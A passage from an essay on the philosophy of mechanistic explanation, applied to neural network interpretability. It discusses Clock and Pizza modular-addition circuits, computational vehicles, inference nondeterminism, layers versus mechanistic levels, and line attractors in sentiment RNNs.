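For example, take $p = 7$, $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. As on the weekday circle, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give

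$$\cos w(a+b) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) = 0.62$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = (0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) = 0.78$$

The point (0.62, 0.78) is one step around the circle, where the number 1 is. This is correct, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
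| Total for $k=1,2,3$ | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the steps are so small that the runners-up score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this problem, because the correct answer scores highest at every frequency while the runners-up differ. The trained network uses five of the 56 possible frequencies.

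### Evidence for the algorithm

The embedding matrix has substantial values at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The matrix that converts neuron outputs into scores can be reconstructed from only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' outputs.

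Individual neurons also fit the algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explains over 85% of the variance. These neurons therefore form groups by frequency. The 44 neurons for frequency 14, for example, affect the scores almost entirely at that frequency. Two attention heads compute similar products, while the other two only amplify the embeddings.

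Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the network, which had a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Replacing the 433 neurons' outputs with the values from their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' outputs raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. The simplified algorithm performs better than the network it describes, so what it leaves out is probably noise and not a second method of adding. This evidence for rotation is stronger than the evidence for the language model that adds months, whose calendar circle turned out not to do the adding.

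### A second way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they don't all use this algorithm, which they call the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention pattern so that it no longer depended on the input, the network learned another algorithm, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

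$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

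The two algorithms produce different scores. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair of numbers, but the Pizza multiplies this by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Modulo 7, the Pizza would give the correct answer a score of 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The reduced network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The full network avoids such failures by combining several circles.

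Gradually restoring attention produced a sharp switch from the Pizza to the Clock. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings. The researchers left the rest for future study, including some that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Knowing that a network adds perfectly and uses circles is therefore not enough to determine its mechanism.

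### Physical vehicles for an abstract sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count mathematical relations as mechanisms, because they hold whatever the causal structure of the world is. For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7 whether or not any network exists. The identity for the cosine of a sum also holds for a Pizza network, which doesn't use it in the way the Clock does. An explanation of the addition network therefore has to include a claim that could have been false, namely that some of the network's states vary as $\cos w(a+b)$ and that others depend on them.

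This still doesn't identify the parts. Kaiser requires entities to be concrete material objects located in space and time, and an angle of 154.3 degrees has no location in the computer.

One answer comes from Gualtiero Piccinini, whose *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defined a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, according to a general rule. His 2015 book *Physical Computation* replaces the strings with medium-independent vehicles, a term Rabiza also uses, which the mechanism manipulates according to a rule. The medium could be silicon chips, neurons, or wooden levers and pulleys, as Rescorla explains in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*.

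In the addition network, the vehicles are the physical states that store its activations. On an ordinary digital chip, each binary digit is a range of voltages that the circuits treat alike, and 16 or 32 digits make up one number. The rule is the forward pass with the trained weights. If we follow Kaiser strictly, the entity is the piece of memory, and the vehicle is a state of that memory. The angle describes how one such state relates to others.

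Vehicles are passive, so the mechanism must also include an active entity that manipulates them. Each neuron in a brain is a separate cell, but on a chip the same arithmetic circuits can compute one artificial neuron after another. The only hardware specific to an artificial neuron is the memory that holds its weights. The active entity is then the processor, configured by those weights, and "neuron 12" names one of the computations it performs.

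In the Brains Blog post *Does Computation Require Representation*, Piccinini says a computing system's vehicles don't have to represent anything. Some philosophers object that without representation, we can't tell which function a system computes. A device that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means "true", but OR if high means "false".

The same thing happens with modular addition. Suppose we relabel the numbers 0 to 6 as the powers of two from 1 to 64. The network that adds 3 and 5 to get 1 modulo 7 now multiplies 8 by 32 to get 2 modulo 127. This works for every pair, because $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 127.

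One reply is that the physical transformation from inputs to outputs determines which computation takes place, and that "adding" and "multiplying" are further interpretations of it. If so, the vehicles and the operations on them can explain why the network produces a particular output token, but whether that token means "1" depends on how people use it. This fits the earlier distinction between vehicle and content.

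### Does medium independence leave a mechanism?

Haimovici (2013) finds a conflict in Piccinini's account. Mechanists emphasize the structure of a mechanism's components and activities, but descriptions of computations identify them only by their functions. Without structural detail, a computational explanation seems incomplete as a mechanistic one. But if we add details about a particular chip, the explanation no longer applies to the same computation on other hardware.

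Piccinini answers that a mechanistic explanation needs only the structural properties that are relevant at the appropriate level. For computation, these are the ways the vehicles can vary. Critics think this requirement is too weak, because every functional description constrains the hardware to the same extent. Calling something a pump, for example, implies that it can move a fluid. If such a constraint is enough, "mechanistic" adds nothing to "functional". The same criticism applies to Rabiza's reply that a network description is a sketch that still constrains the hardware.

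Another response is to distinguish which computation a system performs from how a particular machine performs it. We can identify the computation by describing the system's functions without mentioning the medium, but to explain how the machine performs it, we have to describe its voltages, circuits and memory. This second explanation is mechanistic in the full sense and doesn't need to be medium-independent.

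This response removes the conflict, but the Clock and the Pizza show that the first question covers more than inputs and outputs. The two algorithms give the same answers but differ in their intermediate states and in what depends on those states. Researchers can test these differences by intervening, and we can describe them without mentioning silicon. A medium-independent description can therefore include a good deal of the causal organization that mechanists want, even though it leaves out what the parts are made of.

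Maley raises another problem in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, which is that "medium-independent" can have two meanings. Some philosophers use it for something literally abstract, and others for a physical thing described without most of its details. Nothing abstract can be in a computer's memory or cause a later state, so only the second meaning allows vehicles to be parts of a mechanism.

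### Heads and attention patterns on a chip

If the parts are physical, we should be able to find them in the hardware. This is difficult for attention patterns, because FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, mixes the tokens' values in the right proportions without ever storing the whole grid of those proportions.

For example, suppose a head attends to three tokens with exponentiated scores of 1, 3 and 4, and their values are the single numbers 8, 0 and 4. The head weights these values by 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, so its output is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A simplified version of FlashAttention processes the tokens in blocks, keeping one running total of the exponentiated scores multiplied by their values and another of the exponentiated scores alone.

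| Tokens processed | Scores × values | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| first two | 8 | 4 |
| all three | 24 | 8 |

Dividing 24 by 8 gives 3 again, although the chip has never computed the proportion 1/8.

By a strict physical standard, then, the attention pattern is not even a short-lived state of the machine. It is still a fact about the run, because the first token did contribute with a weight of 1/8, even though nothing in the machine recorded that weight. The pattern is therefore better described as a relation between stored quantities than as a part. To replace the pattern with another, researchers have to use a program that computes it explicitly, so the physical process they experiment on differs somewhat from the one in FlashAttention.

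The blocks can also be on separate chips, which is one way to process very long texts. One chip then contributes 8 and 4, the other contributes 16 and 4, and neither has the head's output until they combine their totals. The head is still an entity, because the components of a mechanism can be spread out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. But chip boundaries are no better a guide to the components than the architecture's boundaries were.

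The key–value cache is the opposite case. A language model generates one token at a time, and in GPT-style models the keys and values at earlier positions don't change when a new token arrives, so the system usually keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. The memory that holds the cache fits Kaiser's description of an entity much better than an attention pattern does, since it is material, has a location and can last through thousands of forward passes. Yet the cache doesn't appear in the transformer's equations, and the result is the same if the machine recomputes everything. The cache helps explain why the model responds quickly, but an explanation of which word it produces can refer to the keys and values without mentioning the cache.

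### When other people's requests change the output

Hardware can also affect which token a language model chooses. Even if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different answers. This is partly because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

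Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, since a program that always adds in the same order makes the same errors every time. Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated this in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", a September 2025 post on the company's blog, *Connectionism*. They found that outputs vary mostly because server load varies.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the programs divide up long sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other requests are in the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but a user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

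Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of this work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. When the programs added numbers in an order that didn't depend on the batch, all the outputs matched. Morph reports that full determinism adds about 34% overhead.

The number format matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that instability on a set of competition mathematics problems was about 5 to 11 times as large with BF16 as with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its rounding is eight times finer.

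Differences this small usually have no visible effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size hardly changes a model's internal activations on the prompt. But if the two top-scoring tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can change completely.

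We therefore have to choose what counts as a vehicle. If a vehicle is an exact string of binary digits, the rule includes the order of every addition, and what it does with a prompt depends partly on other people's requests. If a vehicle is an approximate value, the rule is the ordinary forward pass and the differences are noise from the hardware. On this second view, we can explain computationally why two tokens had almost equal scores, but not why one of them was chosen.

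Whether an explanation should include the hardware depends on the phenomenon. The addition network's loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer, so rounding could almost never change that answer, and approximate values are enough to explain it. To explain why a chatbot gave two different answers to the same prompt, we need to include the hardware.

### Order without duration

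According to Kaiser, activities have characteristic durations, rates and phases. A network's operations have phases, as a curve detector's firing does. But the equations do not specify how long the operations take, and slower hardware would produce the same answer.

It is better to say that the equations describe types of activity, and that only their physical executions are components of a mechanism, than to conclude, as a dualist could, that these operations are not activities. Every execution takes some time, so it meets Kaiser's requirement that activities be temporally extended, although its duration is a property of the machine, not the algorithm.

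How long each operation takes doesn't affect the answer, because the machine starts each operation only when its inputs are ready. Heart valves don't work this way, so their speed matters. The equations therefore depend on physical organization that they don't describe.

The equations also leave much of the order of computation open, because they require only that each result be available before another operation uses it. The addition network can compute its five frequencies one after another or all at once. A language model usually takes all the tokens of a prompt through one layer before starting the next layer, but when it generates text, it takes each new token through every layer before starting on the next token.

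The equations also don't specify the order of the additions within a sum, because in exact arithmetic the order makes no difference. On real hardware it occasionally does. The order depends on the batch size, which depends on how many requests arrive at about the same time, so the rate of requests can affect which word the model produces even though it isn't in the equations.

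## Layers and mechanistic levels

A network's equations leave much of the order of computation open, but they fix the order of its layers. Researchers often call the later layers "higher", but this differs from what philosophers mean by higher levels. Someone who confuses the two may conclude that each layer is made of the layers before it.

### What makes a level higher

According to Craver's *Levels* (2015), an item $X$'s activity, $\phi$, is at a lower mechanistic level than a system $S$'s activity, $\psi$, if and only if $\phi$ is a component, or relevant part, of $\psi$. A relevant part lies within the whole in space or time and contributes to what the whole does.

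*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) uses the example of the eye, which turns light into a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. The lens focuses light onto the retina. The retina contains rods, cells whose electrical state changes with the light, and each rod contains rhodopsin, a molecule that absorbs light. Going from the eye to the retina, then to a rod and then to rhodopsin takes us down three levels, because each item is a working part of the one before. The retina is not a level below the lens, even though light reaches it later, because it is not part of the lens.

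Layers are ordered in sequence, like the lens and the retina. Craver calls this kind of ordering "levels of processing" and gives the example of visual information passing from the retina through a relay station to the visual cortex. In *Levels of mechanisms*, he classes these as causal levels. For any use of levels, he recommends asking what is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. The table gives the answers for layers, mechanistic levels and Marr's levels, which researchers also apply to networks.

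| | What it ranks | What puts one above another | What puts two on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | stages of a computation | coming later | having the same depth |
| Mechanistic levels | activities of wholes and parts | having the other as a component | nothing of importance |
| Marr's levels | descriptions of one system | being realized by the other | answering the same kind of question |

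Any two layers of a network have an order, but mechanistic levels are defined only within a given mechanism, so many pairs of items can't be ranked by level. Craver says it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is at a higher or lower level than the filtering units of the kidney, because neither is part of the other. The question also has no answer for a name mover head and a neuron that contributes only to verb agreement, even if both are in the same model.

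### Is a window detector part of a car detector?

The car neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 combines the outputs of earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues say that one can see how a car is "composed from wheels and windows". This wording suggests a part–whole relation, and windows are parts of cars. But it doesn't follow that window detectors are parts of car detectors, because what a neuron detects is distinct from the neuron itself.

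The window and wheel detectors are causes of the car neuron's firing. They act first, and changing their outputs changes the car neuron's output, but not the reverse, because InceptionV1 passes information only forwards. Craver and Bechtel point out that causal dependence usually runs in one direction, whereas a whole and its parts change together. The parts of the car neuron's firing are its steps, the weighted sum and the nonlinear function.

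If we instead want to explain how the network detects cars, that process begins with an image and ends when the car neuron fires. The responses of the window and wheel detectors and the firing of the car neuron are all stages of this process, so they are components of it, one level down.

Craver discusses a similar ambiguity in long-term potentiation, in which rapid stimulation strengthens the connection between two neurons, partly by opening certain receptors. A researcher who opened the receptors directly could strengthen the connection, but would have caused only the last part of the process, skipping the stimulation and the steps between it and the receptors' opening. We could do the same to InceptionV1 by showing it a photograph of a beach and setting the window and wheel detectors to high values. If the car neuron fired, we would have caused it to fire without the network going through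 the process of detecting a car in an image.

Window detectors are parts of the mechanism for detecting cars, but not parts of the car detector itself. An experiment that changes the window detectors' outputs and records the car detector's response gives the same result whether we want to explain how the car detector works or how the network detects cars.

*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if the functions of parts depend on a perspective, the levels of a mechanism do too, so we can't be realists about levels but not about functions. The realist reply that Kaiser describes still seems available for the car detector. We choose whether to explain the firing or the whole process, but the weights determine which neurons contribute to each.

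### Mechanisms that span several layers

InceptionV1 also contains a four-layer circuit for recognizing dog heads. Olah and colleagues found that three of these layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons that respond to both then detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. Some information about the parts of the head reaches these neurons without going through either pathway.

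This circuit has several mechanistic levels, and they don't match its layers. The phenomenon is recognizing a dog's head. The activity of the left-facing pathway is one level down, and the firing of a single neuron in that pathway is one level below that. The pathway spans three layers, so its neurons are at different depths, but each is a part of the pathway in the same way.

Induction is another example of this, with fewer parts. The previous-token head is in an earlier layer than the induction head and affects what the induction head attends to, so the two are related as cause and effect. Both are also parts of the mechanism that continues the pattern, which includes one head from each of two layers but not the rest of either layer. Craver describes the synapse similarly, as part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, united by their joint activity.

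The distinction also helps with the earlier worry about mutual manipulability. When researchers change the task and a head behaves differently, the whole mechanism seems to have acted on its own part. Craver and Bechtel discuss a tennis player whose muscle cells begin to consume more glucose when a match starts. Nerve signals to the muscles, which are part of playing tennis, cause this change, and the match as a whole has no additional effect. Likewise, when a model receives a sentence about Mary and John, its early heads process the names as part of the mechanism's activity, and their outputs cause the name movers to attend to "Mary". The critics are therefore right that the change in the name movers is an ordinary effect. The name movers can still be components, but the experiment alone can't establish that they are.

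### Is a layer a component?

Craver uses the example of his own dog, which could be divided into a front quarter, two midsections and a hindquarter. He argues that these pieces are parts in a formal sense but don't match the animal's natural divisions. Biologists look instead for parts that interact in definite ways and contribute to something the animal does.

A layer is partly like one of these slices. In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so the boundary between these layers separates heads with the same role. Layer 5 also contains heads outside the circuit, so treating the whole layer as a component of the mechanism would include those heads and leave out the induction heads in layer 6.

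But the boundaries between layers make a causal difference, unlike the cuts through the dog. In a forward pass, a head's output can affect heads in later layers but not other heads in its own layer.

The attention heads within one layer have very little organization. The layer adds their outputs together, so their joint output is an aggregate by Wimsatt's conditions, and Craver reserves the word "mechanism" for wholes that are not aggregates. A full layer of the standard design is slightly more organized, because its MLP reads the residual stream after the heads have written to it. Transformers that run attention and the MLP in parallel don't have this order.

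We shouldn't expect training to make each layer a self-contained unit. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, retell Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers who keep being interrupted. One has to hold all the pieces together until the watch is complete and loses everything at each interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies and loses only the unfinished one. Simon concludes that evolved systems probably have nearly independent parts. This argument doesn't obviously apply to a transformer, because training usually adjusts all the layers together, and no layer has to work before the others exist.

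### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Researchers can investigate a layer by removing it from a trained network, exchanging it with its neighbour or running it more than once. These interventions test different things. Let $f$ and $g$ be the changes that two consecutive layers make to the residual stream $x$. The results are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big)\\
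\text{first layer deleted:}\quad & x + g(x)\\
\text{layers swapped:}\quad & x + g(x) + f\big(x + g(x)\big)\\
\text{first layer repeated:}\quad & x' + g(x'), \quad x' = x + f(x) + f\big(x + f(x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Deleting a layer from a transformer is the same as ablating everything the layer writes to the residual stream. The rest of the stream still reaches the next layer. In a network without a residual stream, the next layer would receive the deleted layer's input in place of its output. If the network then failed, this might show only that the next layer couldn't use that input.

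A layer can be essential to a particular mechanism even if a transformer keeps most of its accuracy without it. Suppose a model correctly predicts 50 of every 100 tokens, and two of these predictions depend on induction. If we delete the layer that contains the model's only previous-token head, and nothing else changes, the model still gets 48 right. It keeps 96% of its accuracy but can no longer continue arbitrary patterns. Average accuracy on ordinary text doesn't specify the phenomenon precisely enough to show which components are responsible for it. Backup heads can also hide a layer's contribution, as they do for a single head.

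Swapping two layers keeps all the weights and changes only their order, so it tests organization more directly than deletion, which removes an entity. If neither layer reads anything the other writes, both orders give the same result. If a neuron in the second layer reads what the first layer writes, the swap makes the neuron run before that input is written. The first layer can still write its output after the swap, whereas deleting the layer would remove that output too.

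"Layer" can mean a stage of computation or a set of weights, and the two counts differ in models designed to run the same block of layers several times. If a block has four layers and runs eight times, the computation has 32 stages but only four sets of layer weights. A stage is something that happens, while a set of weights is a continuant, something that persists through time. These models pose no special problem for the new mechanists, since one entity can appear in a mechanism more than once, but they do show that a later stage need not involve a different entity.

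A mechanism's organization doesn't have to follow the order of the weights. In an ordinary transformer, a previous-token head and an induction head in the same layer can't work together. If the layer ran twice, the induction head could read on the second run what the previous-token head wrote on the first. The two heads would then form an induction mechanism because of when they act, even though they are at the same depth in the block.

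### Marr's levels

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses, and the third concerns the hardware. For the modular addition network, the computation is addition modulo 113, the procedure is the Clock algorithm, and the hardware is the chip.

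Craver interprets Marr's levels as levels of realization. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and in the right context the algorithm realizes the computation. Context matters because one algorithm can serve different computations. For example, a device that subtracts can divide if its inputs are logarithms. To divide 1,000 by 10, it subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2, the base-10 logarithm of 100.

All three descriptions apply to the whole system, so they are not related as whole and part. Moving from addition to the Clock therefore changes the description but not the mechanistic level. The Clock is not a part of addition, as a rod is part of the retina, or an earlier stage of it, as one layer is earlier than another. We go down a mechanistic level when we move from the Clock to one of its steps, such as comparing the result with the possible answers.

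Computation and hardware are hard to place in one hierarchy of mechanistic levels. If we describe a step of an algorithm, such as multiplying two coordinates, only by its effect on numbers, the step doesn't contain voltages in the way that a rod cell contains rhodopsin. We therefore can't simply put the chip at a level below the algorithm's steps.

One solution is to treat the multiplication and the physical process that carries it out as one activity under two descriptions. Both are then at the same level, and the switching of individual circuits is one level below. This works well when each step of the algorithm has its own physical process, but less well when a chip uses the same circuits for several artificial neurons, or with FlashAttention, which never stores the attention pattern that appears in the equations. The other solution is to keep two hierarchies, one for the algorithm and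 one for the machine, connected by realization. This seems better for neural networks, because parts of the algorithm often don't correspond one to one with parts of the machine. The drawback is that the mechanistic levels of a network no longer continue down to physics in a single series.

### Do levels add anything to composition?

Some philosophers think that "mechanistic levels" is just another name for composition. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, bases this criticism on the question of when two things are at the same level. Craver earlier proposed that two things are at the same level if both are components of one mechanism and neither is part of the other.

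Induction shows a problem with this criterion. The criterion puts the previous-token head and the induction head at the same level. It also puts the previous-token head at the same level as the induction head's matching of queries with keys, because that matching is part of the induction head but not of the previous-token head. If two things at the same level as a third are also at the same level as each other, then the induction head is at the same level as its own part.

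We could avoid this by counting only direct components, those that are not parts of any other component. The two heads would still share a level, but the previous-token head's copying and the induction head's matching would not, because they are direct components of different heads. Yet the copying makes the matching possible, since the output of one head's $W_{OV}$ feeds the other's $W_{QK}$. This is hard to reconcile with Craver and Bechtel's view that causes act only within levels.

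Craver responds by giving up the criterion. Eronen reports that Craver no longer thinks one is necessary, and in *Levels* Craver says that being at the same level has no significance in his account. The claim about causes can still hold in a weaker form, which is that nothing causes an activity that it is part of. Eronen replies that if things can be at different levels but never at the same one, we are no longer talking about levels.

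Eronen also doubts that scientists rely on the notion of mechanistic levels as much as Craver and Bechtel suggest. The phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published over ten years. This is weak evidence about levels themselves, because scientists can describe parts within parts without using the word "level". Eronen grants that it doesn't refute Craver and Bechtel's account.

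His alternative is to speak of composition and scale separately. Scale lets us compare the sizes of a nerve cell and a glutamate ion that isn't part of it, which composition can't do. Similarly, we can compare an attention head and an MLP neuron in GPT-2 small, although neither is part of the other. Leaving out biases, the head has 196,608 weights and the neuron has 1,536, so the head is 128 times as large. We can state this without asking whether the neuron is at a lower level.

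According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James DiFrisco makes a similar criticism, arguing that mechanistic levels have no content beyond claims about what particular things are composed of. He would define levels by time scales instead. This would be hard to apply to a neural network's equations, which don't specify how long anything takes. We would have to time a particular machine or count the operations that must happen in sequence.

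Defenders of mechanistic levels accept much of this description but deny that it is a fault. According to the Encyclopedia, they see it as an advantage that things at one level needn't be of the same kind. They can also point out that mechanistic levels require a part to be relevant to the behaviour as well as contained in the whole. All of a head's weights are parts of the head, but only some may contribute to a given behaviour. Eronen can accept this requirement too, since he speaks of "mechanistic composition".

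The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to keep the word "level". *Defending Levels* calls eliminating it an over-reaction and recommends keeping its different senses distinct, while *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* explores dropping it except in narrow uses. The case for dropping it is stronger for neural networks, because readers can easily mistake levels for layers. Researchers can instead write that a head is "part of" the induction mechanism, which states everything Craver's definition requires and implies nothing about the head's depth.

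## Recurrent networks: explanation by dynamics and by process

To say that one thing is part of another, researchers must first identify parts. Some explain a network without doing this, by describing how its whole state changes over time. The approach suits recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and feed their own state back into themselves:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is a vector that holds all the information the network retains after token $t$. The vector $x_t$ represents that token, and the update $F$ uses the same weights at every step.

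In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. The activity of its units looked inscrutable when they plotted each one separately, so they studied the network's whole state.

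### States that barely move

Their method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards it, it is an attractor. If they approach it along some directions and leave along others, it is a saddle. Running a network until it settles will find attractors but not saddles, so Sussillo and Barak search directly for states that hardly move. For a network that updates in steps, the search minimizes

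$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units and the 0 means that the network receives no input. The search starts from many states that the network visits during its task.

Near a fixed point $h^*$, a linear rule approximates the update:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + B\,x_t$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of a small change in each unit's current value on every unit's next value. $B$ does the same for the input. The eigenvectors of $J$, called modes, are directions along which displacements evolve independently. At every token, the network multiplies its displacement along a mode by that mode's eigenvalue, $\lambda$. The displacement dies out if $\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, and grows if $\lambda$ is outside that range.

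Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three binary values, which brief input pulses could change. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three values, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to a different memory. This is good evidence that the saddle governs the switch. The other two fixed points had no obvious use, so a fixed point can exist without contributing to the task.

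### Remembering with an eigenvalue near 1

A one-dimensional network is enough to show how storing evidence can depend on an eigenvalue. Suppose $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for a neutral one. A 175-word review begins with two positive words, ends with a negative one and is otherwise neutral. The network classifies the review as positive if the final state is above zero.

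| $\lambda$ | Tokens until an effect falls to 37% | Share of the first word's effect left at the end | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | never | 1 | 1 |

The second column gives the mode's time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. Only the last two networks retain enough information about the opening to answer correctly.

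If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every value of $h$ is a fixed point when there is no input, so the fixed points form a line. If a second direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5, the state $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 2)$ and then $(3, 1)$ without input. The state moves toward the line but keeps its position along it, so the line is called a line attractor.

### What the sentiment networks do

In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points close to a single curve. The curve ran roughly along the direction in state space used to compute the network's output. At these points, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, while the average review has about 175 words. Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "bad" the other way, and neutral words had little effect. When the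 researchers started the network in a random state it might visit and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

According to the linear approximation, the slowest mode contributes the following to the state $k$ tokens after the word $x$:

$$\lambda^k\, r\,(\ell^\top B x)$$

The vector $\ell$ determines how much of the word's effect enters the mode, and $r$ is the direction in which the network stores that part. Like a weight component, a mode reads along one direction and writes along another, but it depends on all the recurrent weights together and on the fixed point around which the researchers linearize.

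They found similar behaviour across four architectures and three datasets and concluded that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracy figures fit this conclusion. On Yelp, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4%, and the LSTM scored 95.1%. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four recurrent networks.

The researchers point out that the line attractor doesn't account for phrases such as "not bad". The linear approximation was also off by about 10% at each step, and the errors accumulated, so a linearized LSTM classified whole reviews much worse than the original. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed up with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, and the analysis linked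 each modifier to an additional mode whose effect faded.

### Can dynamics explain without parts?

This explanation refers to states, fixed points and eigenvalues but to no particular neuron. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, treat dynamical explanation as an alternative to mechanistic explanation. A mechanistic explanation divides an activity into subfunctions and assigns them to components. They ask whether an activity can always be divided this way, for instance when large populations of neurons synchronize. On a strong reading, we can explain a system by its dynamics even if we never find its parts.

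The sentiment networks give this reading some support. An LSTM has gates and a basic recurrent network has none, so a list of the LSTM's parts would not explain why both accumulate evidence in the same way. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that one kind of dynamical explanation doesn't fit the mechanist framework and is better understood as a minimal model, which explains why different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter. The similarity between the sentiment networks has only been observed, so a complete explanation of Ross's kind would also have to show why the architectural differences don't affect it.

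Mechanists have replied that dynamical models may describe a phenomenon without explaining it. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, say that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. One of their examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of people moving two fingers rhythmically. The model predicts that people who alternate the fingers will switch to moving them in unison as they speed up. Its main variable, the difference in timing between the fingers, describes the behaviour to be explained, not the nervous system that produces it.

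The objection has less force against the line attractor. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated $J$ from the trained network's update instead of fitting an equation to its outputs. The variables in their model correspond to the network's hidden state, which researchers can set to any value. A mode doesn't correspond to any single unit, but Kaplan and Craver don't obviously require it to.

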